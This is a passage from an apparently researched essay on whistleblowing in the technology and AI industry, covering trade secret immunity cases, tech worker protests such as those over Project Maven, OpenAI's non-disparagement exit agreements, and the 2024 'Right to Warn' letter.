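The immunity doesn't stop a company from suing, and the employee may have to spend time and money to establish it. In an early case, *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a former employee had given company documents to his lawyer, and Unum sued before he had filed any case. The court refused to dismiss the claim. As Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) explains, a court at that stage has to accept the complaint's allegations, and Unum's complaint did not make clear what violation Loftus was reporting.

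Menell objected in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) that Congress had wanted to stop companies from using non-disclosure agreements to discourage reports of illegal activity, and to spare whistleblowers the cost and risk of a trade secret case. A Proskauer lawyer quoted by PacerMonitor replied that the court was only saying "too soon" and that employees should have to prove the defence with evidence. That rule is reasonable for most defences, but an employee who must litigate for months to prove this one has already suffered much of the harm it was meant to prevent.

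Later courts were more willing to end such cases early. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a former employee sued for discrimination, and the company responded with a trade secret claim because she had given its documents to her lawyer. The court dismissed the company's claim, the first dismissal under the immunity. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* notes that the court readily treated her discrimination claims as reports of a suspected violation. This supports Katyal's reading of the act, although the employee was complaining about her own treatment, not an algorithm.

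In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio went further. Michael Pircio worked for a consultancy that helped the energy company FirstEnergy comply with Sarbanes-Oxley. After news of a political corruption case implicating a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, he downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who sent them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the companies, the consultancy had already dismissed him by then. They argued that he might have had other motives, and that the immunity covered disclosing a secret but not acquiring one. The court rejected both arguments. It said that he could have had other motives and still be protected if the files had gone only to his lawyer and the government, and that it would make almost no sense to protect him for handing over a document but not for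 obtaining it. The case would be different for an employee who broke into a system or used the secrets to compete with their owner.

The court did not decide whether the consultancy had wrongfully dismissed Pircio, because that was a question of state law. The immunity does not cover dismissal, so the engineer in the example would need a separate employment law to protect her job. One such law is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, but it does not list an employee's own lawyer among the recipients of protected disclosures.

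### Weak law and invisible bias

Katyal says that discrimination law often fails to reach biased algorithms, yet she relies on an immunity that covers only reports of suspected violations of law. The weaker the law on discrimination, the fewer reports the immunity protects. Her partial answer is that companies might become more careful merely because an employee could report them, even when it is unclear whether they have broken any law. That would work best on managers who were unsure of the law, and less well on a company whose lawyers were confident that its model was lawful.

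The same limit matters more for the dangers that worried Dafoe, which usually broke no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that employees of AI companies can disclose a trade secret to the government only if it concerns a violation of law. The institute also wanted to protect reports of serious risks that break no law. It did not want to protect every disclosure about the most advanced models, because a company could then obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff.

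Employees may also often fail to recognise bias. Katyal quotes the researcher Christian Sandvig, who pointed out that an algorithm may behave badly only with particular data. At a large company, one team may write the code, another may prepare the data, and only the customer may see the results. Each team could do careful work without noticing the discrimination. An investigator given only the code would have to run data through it to learn much.

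Katyal borrows a distinction from the sociologist Jenna Burrell. An algorithm can be opaque because someone is hiding it, because only specialists can read it, or because machine learning is too complex for anyone to follow. Whistleblowers can do a lot about concealment, and they can explain technical matters to an official, but they can't explain a machine learning system that they don't understand themselves.

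In one of Katyal's examples, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and some of its employees must have known. By contrast, an error in STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, occurred so rarely that even the developer had trouble detecting it. A promise of immunity would not have helped there, but letting outside experts examine the code might have. She also describes Italian traffic lights that officials and companies may have rigged to catch more drivers, which were discovered because of the unusual number of fines. She does not credit an insider with any of these discoveries.

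Katyal recognised that companies might also respond by letting fewer employees see the code, and that some employees might take far more than they needed. She quoted a judge who refused to let disgruntled staff "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of documents. She concluded that the immunity was an imperfect first step and proposed a matching exception to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### Later scholarship

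Some later writers preferred to make companies disclose more, so that less would depend on employees coming forward. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that people who make decisions on others' behalf but have interests of their own can hide self-serving behaviour behind appeals to trade secrecy. They propose a test for when a decision-maker should have to disclose how an algorithm works. A note in the California Law Review, *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity*, recommends both requiring disclosure through sustainability reports and protecting whistleblowers.

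Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, are more sceptical of exceptions to trade secrecy. They expect that exempting areas of public interest would create uncertainty, cover too much and work badly. Their objection is strongest against exceptions that would let the public see the information, and weaker against Katyal's route, which discloses it only to a lawyer, an official or a court.

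Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, has since developed Katyal's argument most fully. She agrees in *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* (2023) that insiders are a vital source of information about a secretive industry, but she pays more attention to gaps in the law. Katyal had presented Wylie as proof that people will come forward without a reward. Bloch-Wehba points out in a shorter version of her argument, *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?* (2023), that no statute would have protected him if Cambridge Analytica had tried to enforce his non-disclosure agreement.

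She also argues that uneven legal protection for whistleblowers distorts what the public learns. If the law protects people who report financial fraud but not those who report data breaches, the public is likely to learn more about fraud. Technology workers have learned to present their concerns as securities violations, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects and can reward people who tell the SEC that a company has misled its investors. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, took tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to the SEC, Congress and the press in 2021. Employees can't use this route if their concerns have nothing to do with investors.

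Congress may react to whistleblowers' disclosures one scandal at a time. Political scientists compare this to waiting for a fire alarm instead of sending out regular patrols. Bloch-Wehba feared that legislators would focus on the latest whistleblower's revelations and neglect, for example, a general privacy law. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) similarly criticized legislators for offering to protect whistleblowers instead of regulating AI. Katyal would probably have agreed, since she turned to insiders only because she expected so little from government.

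Bloch-Wehba wanted Congress to add whistleblower protections to the Federal Trade Commission Act, and expert agencies to consider setting up hotlines. The statutory protections would address a weakness in Katyal's scheme. An engineer who reported a deceptive AI product to the commission might be immune from a trade secret claim, but the Act would not stop her employer from dismissing her. Meanwhile, some technology workers had found protection in labour law, which forbids employers to punish employees for acting together to improve their working conditions.

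## Tech workers' protests and corporate governance, 2018 to 2022

In 2018 thousands of technology workers protested against their employers' contracts and conduct, often after someone had told a journalist about a secret project. These workers, and the researchers who supported them, saw whistleblowing as one of several ways employees could act together to change what a company did, along with petitions, strikes and refusing to do the work.

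The AI Now Institute, then part of New York University, turned this view into a proposal in December 2018. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) made ten recommendations, many of them about bias, surveillance and the use of AI by governments. The fifth was that technology companies should protect "conscientious objectors, employee organizing, and ethical whistleblowers". Meredith Whittaker, who also worked at Google, had helped organise a mass walkout there the month before.

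### A right to know and a right to refuse

Under the fifth recommendation, companies would adopt clear policies to protect conscientious objectors, meaning employees who refuse on ethical grounds to work on projects such as military or policing contracts. Workers would have a right to know what they were working on and could abstain from it without retaliation. Companies would also protect employees who organised their colleagues or raised ethical concerns, as well as "whistleblowing in the public interest".

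The other protections depend on the right to know. An engineer who improves software for recognising objects in video may not know whether a customer will use it to sort holiday clips or drone footage. If she doesn't know, she can't refuse the work or warn anyone about it. Neither Brundage and colleagues nor Dafoe had proposed such a right.

Whittaker and colleagues were thinking mainly of disclosures to journalists. These had informed the public and given an agreed set of facts to protesters, outside researchers and campaigners, who then put pressure on the company. Few statutes would have protected an employee who told a reporter about a lawful contract with the Pentagon. A scheme designed to serve regulators instead protects an employee who tells an official about a violation or a danger, and the official then decides what to do. Conscientious objection differs from both kinds of whistleblowing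 because it need not involve any disclosure.

Whittaker and colleagues addressed the recommendation to companies, not legislators. A company could adopt such a policy within weeks, but it could drop it just as quickly, and an employee punished despite the policy might have no claim in court. They also did not explain what makes a whistleblower "ethical", or who would decide whether a disclosure served the public interest. This is a serious gap for military projects, where a leak might inform the public but also endanger people.

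They wanted government to oversee AI alongside organised workers. Their first recommendation was to give agencies that supervise sectors such as health and criminal justice more power to audit it. They also wanted ordinary employees on company boards and a waiver of trade secrecy by companies that supply AI to governments, which would have removed the obstacle that Katyal was trying to get around. In 2024 the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras was still arguing that AI companies had no internal mechanism to balance their power over their workers.

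### Christopher Wylie and Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data from an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, who had collected it with a personality quiz app. In 2015 Facebook changed the rules that had allowed this and told Cambridge Analytica to delete the data. The Guardian reported part of the story that December, with little effect. The scandal broke in March 2018, when Wylie, who had left Cambridge Analytica years before, spoke on the record and gave journalists documents. Meyer (2018) credited a whistleblower with making the incident public, and reported that Britain's privacy regulator believed Cambridge Analytica had kept the data and shared it with others.

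Cambridge Analytica announced in May 2018 that it was closing. In October the British regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed, as Meyer noted in *A Facebook Fine for the Cambridge Analytica Scandal May Not Be Big* (2018). Facebook appealed, then dropped the appeal and agreed to pay. According to the South China Morning Post's *Facebook agrees to pay fine over Cambridge Analytica scandal*, the European data protection law that took effect in 2018 would have allowed a fine of up to 4% of the company's annual turnover.

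In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook. Clifford Chance's *FTC's $5 Billion Penalty Against Facebook* (2019) described it as far larger than any earlier penalty in the world for violations of privacy or cyber security. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) wrote that Facebook might still treat it as a cost of doing business, because it was only a little over a quarter of the company's 2019 profit of nearly $18.5 billion. They also noted that Facebook had already settled with the commission over privacy in 2011 and that the violations had continued.

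After Wylie went to the newspapers, regulators imposed penalties under existing privacy rules. Facebook's own staff played little part. In the most famous protest of 2018, at Google, the staff supplied most of the pressure, and no regulator had a rule to enforce.

### Project Maven and the protests that followed

On 6 March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo reported that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to classify the content of drone videos. Gizmodo did not identify its sources, but Cihon and colleagues thought they were probably Google workers. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies meant mainly to injure people. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon contract for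 cloud computing.

Once Google's staff learned that Project Maven existed, they could put pressure on the managers who had approved it, so the leak did not have to reveal a crime to be effective. Anonymity protected the sources from retaliation, which the law probably would not have done. The protest ended Google's part in the project, but the Pentagon continued it with other contractors.

Whittaker and colleagues noted that Google had not told the public who would oversee its new principles. In August The Intercept, a news site, revealed that Google was also working on Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and staff began another protest. In *Activism by the AI Community*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2020) quotes two anonymous employees who had tired of opposing one project after another and called it "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

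Staff at Google, Microsoft and Amazon used similar tactics on other issues, and Cihon and colleagues recorded several failures as well as successes.

| Company and issue | What staff did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Project Dragonfly | More than 1,000 signed a letter | Later ended the project |
| Google: large payments to executives accused of sexual harassment | About 20,000 walked out in November 2018 | Stopped forcing sexual harassment claims into private arbitration, but refused most other demands |
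| Microsoft: bid for the JEDI contract | Published an open letter | Continued with the bid |
| Amazon: facial recognition for police | Hundreds signed a letter | Kept selling it until 2020 |
| Amazon: AI for oil extraction | About 6,000 signed a letter, and shareholders proposed a resolution | Continued |

Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to the police only after the killing of George Floyd had set off protests across the United States and IBM had left the market. The staff letter may have made this decision more likely, but it had not been enough by itself.

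Labour law clearly applied to the walkout over harassment, which concerned working conditions, but much less clearly to a letter about how the Pentagon would use a product. Several Google employees later said that the company had fired them for organising, and Cihon and colleagues noted that the firings might have been illegal.

### Why managers sometimes gave way

Belfield explained the successes partly with research on collective bargaining. In that research, a side has power if it can make disagreement expensive for the other side and can bear the expense itself. A simple inequality shows how this applies to a disputed project. Managers have a financial reason to give way if

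*n* × *c* + *R* > *V*

where *n* is the number of employees who would quit over the project, *c* is the cost of replacing each of them, *R* is the cost of the bad publicity, and *V* is what the project is worth to the company.

Most of Belfield's factors affect one of these terms. AI specialists were scarce, which raised *c*. Estimates of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Companies that serve the public, such as Google, had more to lose from bad publicity than companies such as Palantir, which relies on a few large clients. Shared values raised *n*. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. The JEDI contract was worth up to $10 billion, which may help explain why Microsoft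 ignored its staff.

Belfield also found weaknesses. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public, even after they left their jobs. He thought AI researchers also had influence as recognised experts whom governments consulted, but that this too depended on the researchers continuing to agree with one another.

In an appendix, Belfield treated work on military AI as needing the consent of several parties. The government and Google's managers seemed to believe that only they had to agree. The protest showed that employees could also block the work, at least at Google.

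Cihon and colleagues studied nine kinds of people and organisations that can influence how a company governs its AI, from managers and investors to the media. They described a sequence in which whistleblowers and organisers have different roles. A worker leaks information about a project, and a journalist publishes it. Other workers can then discuss the project openly because none of them has to be the one who revealed it. An open letter turns their concern into a specific demand. Schuett wrote in a summary for the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* that the best results often come when several kinds of actor work together.

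This sequence works better for some dangers than for others. Cihon and colleagues expected the media to pay most attention to products already in use and to kinds of harm that had already happened. Early research inside a company gets less coverage, and journalists may need a whistleblower to cover it. The accidents that worried Dafoe had never happened and might begin in a laboratory. A journalist would find them harder to explain than a drone contract, and employees might disagree about whether the danger was real.

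### A passing mention of safe channels

Brundage and Belfield helped lead the writing of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a long report on how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their systems. A detailed proposal on whistleblowing would have fit well in the report, since an employee can often tell whether such a statement is true. The report includes whistleblowing in one paragraph but leaves it out of its ten recommendations.

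According to that paragraph, employees can help identify unethical or unsafe practices if they know enough about their organisation's work, feel comfortable raising concerns, and have managers who take them seriously. Brundage, Belfield and their co-authors described company or government policies that secure "safe channels for expressing concerns" as "key foundations" for checking developers' claims. They cited recent revelations about Boeing's engineering culture as a sign of how urgent this was.

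The ten recommendations include outside audits, sharing information about accidents, and measuring computing power. One is to offer cash bounties for reporting bias and safety flaws, but the bounties are meant to attract people who don't work for the developer. Brundage and his co-authors concentrated on measures that they had expertise in and for which a 2019 workshop had identified concrete next steps, so the omission of whistleblowing need not mean that they thought it unimportant.

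Elsewhere in the report they came close to supporting AI Now's right to know, writing that employees can better ensure that their organisation acts responsibly if they know how it divides computing power, data and staff among its projects. They also warned that proving a developer's claim false may change nothing if the people it harms have too little power to demand a correction.

### Gebru, Ozoma and Haugen

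Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper she had co-written. The paper described risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, including their energy use and their tendency to absorb bias from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She replied with conditions and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a departure date. Google said that this was an offer to resign, which it accepted with immediate effect, and that the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Cihon and colleagues also wrote that Google fired her.

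Whether Gebru resigned or was fired matters in law, because someone who has resigned usually can't claim retaliation unless she shows that her employer forced her out. But even a clear dismissal might not have given Gebru a whistleblower's claim, since a paper about the risks of a technology does not report a violation of law. She also had not leaked any secrets. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the dispute brought the paper far more readers, but she did not get her job back.

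Ifeoma Ozoma left Pinterest in 2020 and publicly accused the company of race and sex discrimination, although she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. She then campaigned for California's Silenced No More Act, which the governor signed in October 2021. The act bars employers from using confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses in agreements made from January 2022 to stop workers from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment and discrimination. Workers may discuss these acts with anyone, including the press, whereas section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects reports only to certain recipients.

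Ozoma's campaign succeeded where many staff petitions had failed, because it gave workers a right that their employers could not withdraw. But like most laws protecting private-sector employees, the act did not cover an engineer who described a dangerous model that broke no law.

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began to publish stories based on internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen had copied. Facebook's researchers had found, for example, that about a third of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made the feeling worse. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram later that month. Haugen revealed her name on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the coverage gave a false picture of the company.

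The documents let senators and reporters read the research and argue about what it meant, instead of relying on Haugen's word or Zuckerberg's. Haugen had also prepared carefully. A legal charity represented her, and her complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission gave her some protection under Dodd-Frank, though not for what she gave to the newspapers. Few employees could do the same. Facebook responded by restricting access to some of its internal discussions about safety, which might have left the next whistleblower with less to copy. Congress held more hearings but had passed no new law on children's safety online by the end of 2022.

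### Scarce talent and its limits

Belfield opened his study with advice from Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI company DeepMind, who said in 2019 that AI researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. Google's retreat from Maven is the best evidence for this view. The company had little to gain from one contract compared with what it would lose if researchers left for rivals that were eager to hire them.

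Evidence soon began to accumulate that AI specialists had less leverage over their employers than their scarcity suggested. Amazon and Microsoft needed such specialists too, yet they rejected their staff's demands. Gebru was a prominent researcher in a scarce field, and Google let her go anyway. According to Cihon and colleagues, Google also hired a team to moderate its internal forums and ended the regular meetings at which employees could question executives. Both changes made it harder for staff to organise, however much the company needed them.

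Belfield thought workers might lose influence as universities trained more specialists, unless demand grew as fast, and so did Cihon and colleagues. Belfield added that newcomers who had not attended the same small conferences might share fewer values. In April 2024 Google dismissed at least 28 employees after sit-ins against its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 the company removed from its AI principles the pledge not to build weapons, which had been the most lasting result of the Maven protest.

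AI researchers were still scarce enough to have bargaining power, but this did not guarantee that they would use it for safety. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. Staff can still overrule a board when nearly all of them agree. In this case they did so to restore a manager rather than to stop a project, and many had a financial reason to want him back because they held shares in the company.

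Not all workers had that power. Whittaker and colleagues noted that Google had more contract workers than direct employees in 2018, and that the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies were often badly paid. These workers may see harms that engineers don't, but companies can easily replace them.

Bargaining power is also less useful to an employee who has secret information than to a large group with a public grievance. An engineer who discovers a dangerous test result may be one of five people with permission to see it. She can't collect 3,000 signatures without revealing the result to 3,000 people, and if she resigns in protest, her confidentiality agreement may still forbid her to explain why.

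## Exit agreements and the call for a right to warn, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months the White House was questioning the heads of AI companies about the dangers of their work. But experts paid little attention to whistleblowing until May 2024, when a journalist revealed that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticise it. Less than three weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies called for a right to warn the public.

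### Expert opinion after ChatGPT

In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, surveyed experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The 51 respondents, about half of whom worked at companies trying to build AGI, rated 50 statements about what these companies should do. None of the statements mentioned whistleblowers (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*).

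The nearest statement was that companies should report accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors" and to each other. Of the 51 respondents, 49 agreed and one disagreed. But reporting by the company works only if its managers know about the accident and are willing to admit it. Participants at a workshop held alongside the survey mentioned that plaintiffs might use the disclosed risks as evidence in lawsuits, which gives managers a reason to keep quiet.

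Schuett and colleagues also asked respondents what their list had left out, and one answered that companies should adequately protect whistleblowers. Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, and Avin had both helped to raise the subject in 2018 and both took part in the survey, so at most one of them gave this answer.

In October 2023, 25 prominent researchers made the same suggestion to governments. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that regulators "should mandate whistleblower protections", incident reporting, registration of frontier systems and monitoring of supercomputer use. They feared that companies would cut corners on safety to get ahead, and thought that voluntary tests shortly before a release would give governments too little information. They also wanted developers to be legally liable for safety claims that proved false,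 and an employee may be the first to know when a claim is false.

Bengio and colleagues published their paper in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, three days after the news site Vox published its first article on OpenAI's exit agreements. The paper did not specify which reports the law should protect or who should receive them.

### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, a financial stake in the company that they earned over time. Equity that an employee has already earned is called vested, and companies do not normally take it back. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI put it at risk when people left. The papers worked as follows:

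1. OpenAI told departing employees that to keep their vested equity they had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days. Such a document usually just gives up the right to sue.
2. By signing, they also promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives.
3. They could not tell anyone that they had made this promise.
4. If they refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, they could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

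Some people had much less than 60 days to decide. Vox later obtained hundreds of pages of documents and found two cases in which OpenAI's offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and understand a long contract. OpenAI could also put pressure on people by excluding them from share sales. Its shares did not trade on an exchange, so employees could generally turn them into cash only at sales the company arranged.

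The promise covered opinions and public facts as well as secrets. The 2016 immunity for disclosing trade secrets would not have helped much, since someone can call a company reckless in a newspaper without revealing a secret. California's Silenced No More Act also did not help people whose worries about AI involved nothing unlawful.

The ban on revealing the promise also misled outsiders. Suppose half of departing employees would stay silent if they had seen a serious safety problem, and 95% would if they had not seen one. By Bayes' rule, someone who hears nothing from a former employee should multiply the odds of a problem by 0.5/0.95, which roughly halves them. If a contract keeps almost everyone silent in both cases, the ratio is close to one and the silence is almost no evidence either way. But outsiders who don't know about the contract will still find the silence reassuring.

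### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 and resigned in 2024. Piper quotes him as saying he left because he was "losing confidence that it [OpenAI] would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign the exit agreement.

The encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts the equity Kokotajlo risked at about $2 million. He estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote at the time that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

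He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so by refusing the second agreement he kept the right to give his opinion of OpenAI, but not to publish its secrets. He confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his equity, but when he refused to sign he expected to lose it. Most employees would find such a decision very hard, and a rule that relies on people willing to give up most of their wealth will not produce many reports.

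### Six days in May

After Piper's article appeared on 17 May, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told her that they understood this to be a change of policy. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation". Gizmodo quotes his statement that he "did not know this was happening and I should have".

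Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave staff a slightly different account. In a message that the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox, he said that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. But Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days or lose the equity, and Altman had signed company papers in April 2023 that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. The signatures make it hard to regard the provision as the work of a junior lawyer, though they don't prove that either man was lying, since executives sometimes sign documents without reading every clause.

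On 23 May OpenAI gave way and promised former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms, so some of those who knew most may have remained bound. OpenAI did not promise in the memo that its critics could take part in future share sales.

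The provision had lasted about five years, and OpenAI abandoned it within six days of the first article. No regulator or court was involved.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used such clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged this in a forum exchange, said that the wording had been unclear, and announced that the company was dropping the clauses. Habryka disputed part of this in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, writing that he was "very confident" that the agreement offered to at least one employee had not been ambiguous.

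### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, a month before the exit papers became public, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. According to press reports at the time, the company had accused him of leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a podcast interview in June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies, and had shown it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. A major security incident a few weeks later prompted him to share the memo with members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said the leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, as colleagues often did, after removing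 anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him that it dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. It disagreed with his description of its security and said it had dealt with a breach from early 2023 and informed the board before he joined.

The public record does not show which account is right. If a statute like the stimulus act of 2009 had covered Aschenbrenner, he would only have had to show that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have dismissed him for the outside document alone. But California's main whistleblower law protects reports of suspected violations, and poor protection against spies did not clearly violate any law, so he might well have lost even if a court had believed everything he said.

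### Four principles

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory then working for a frontier developer. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had all co-written the *Science* paper, endorsed the letter.

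The signatories argued that AI companies had a lot of non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how large the risks were. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments supervised the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped these employees from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower protections were "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

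Events at OpenAI the month before illustrate the last point. The company had publicly promised the superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI* that Leike also said the team had been starved of resources. Only insiders could see how much computing power the team actually got. Breaking the promise was probably not illegal, so an employee who reported it would have had little protection.

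The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
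3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let these people raise such concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets appropriately.
4. It will not retaliate against those who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle goes further than OpenAI's concession in May, because a company that lets people keep their shares but bars them from selling still hinders a benefit. The second requires anonymity that employees can verify for themselves, since they have little reason to trust a hotline if the company might be able to trace their calls.

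Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless but offering few details. Their confidentiality agreements partly explain the lack of detail, but readers still could not judge from the letter how serious the undisclosed problems were. Readers needed to know this to assess the claim that AI companies were behaving dangerously, though not to assess the case for the four principles.

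### From researchers' question to employees' demand

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues were mainly concerned with criminals and hostile governments misusing AI. The signatories of the 2024 letter were insiders who mainly feared what their own employers might do, and they asked for protection for themselves. The letter is closer to Dafoe's agenda, because he had already worried about developers neglecting safety in a race. But he treated the developers' incentives as an open question, whereas the signatories stated that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

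They were also much more specific than either 2018 text about who should receive reports. Dafoe had suggested incentives for whistleblowers, but they asked only to keep what they had already earned. They did not ask for the right to know what they were working on or to refuse the work, which the AI Now Institute had proposed in December 2018.

Like AI Now, they addressed companies rather than legislators. They asked the companies to make voluntary commitments, even though they did not trust them to share information voluntarily and doubted that special corporate structures would change this. A commitment written into employment contracts would have been more reliable than a published policy. Bengio and colleagues avoided this inconsistency by calling for legal protection, which some legislators later enacted.

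### Going public when other routes fail

The fourth principle is the hardest to defend. An AI developer's confidential files may describe how testers got a model to help design a weapon, or where the company's security is weak. Nobody can take such information back once it is public, and an employee may misjudge how dangerous it is. If Aschenbrenner had sent his memo to a newspaper, for example, foreign spies could have learned about the weaknesses he wanted the company to fix.

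Experts on AI safety took secrecy seriously. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should check research for potential harms before publishing it, and 97% of those who answered the question wanted protection against espionage. About 88% wanted information security to improve along with the models until it matched or exceeded that of intelligence agencies. A company would struggle to meet that standard if any employee could decide to publish its files.

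The signatories of *A Right to Warn* accepted some limits. They agreed that people reporting risks should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also agreed that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Taken together, the principles would allow the following:

| What the employee wants to disclose | If there is no adequate process | If there is an adequate process |
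|---|---|---|
| Criticism that reveals nothing confidential | May go public | May go public |
| Confidential information about a risk | May go public, revealing no more than necessary | Uses the process first; may go public if it fails |

An employee can often give a warning without the dangerous details. She could say that the company released a model after it failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, and leave out the testers' questions. If the company denies the story, an engineer without documents like Frances Haugen's has only her word, and may have to publish more details to be believed.

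The signatories also did not define when a process has failed. If the board investigates a concern and concludes that the risk is acceptable, the board will think the process worked, but the employee may think it failed. An independent organisation with the right expertise could decide between them, but the signatories asked only that it receive concerns.

There is still a good argument for letting employees go public. If they never could, a company could set up a hotline and ignore the calls. Under the letter's terms, employees must first try an adequate process if one exists, so a company that wants to keep its affairs private has a reason to build one they trust. But it could not do this entirely alone, because an adequate process includes access to regulators, and in June 2024 no American regulator had general authority over the safety of AI models.

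The need for secrecy is therefore a good reason to stop employees from publishing weapon recipes or security flaws, but not much of a reason to stop them from telling the public that a company has ignored its own test results. The fourth principle covers both kinds of disclosure. It would be safer if it excluded information that could itself help someone cause a catastrophe. Employees could still take that material to an official or an independent body with secure facilities.

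### The complaint to the securities regulator

Also in June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a seven-page letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. The Washington Post made the letter public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), having obtained it from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley.

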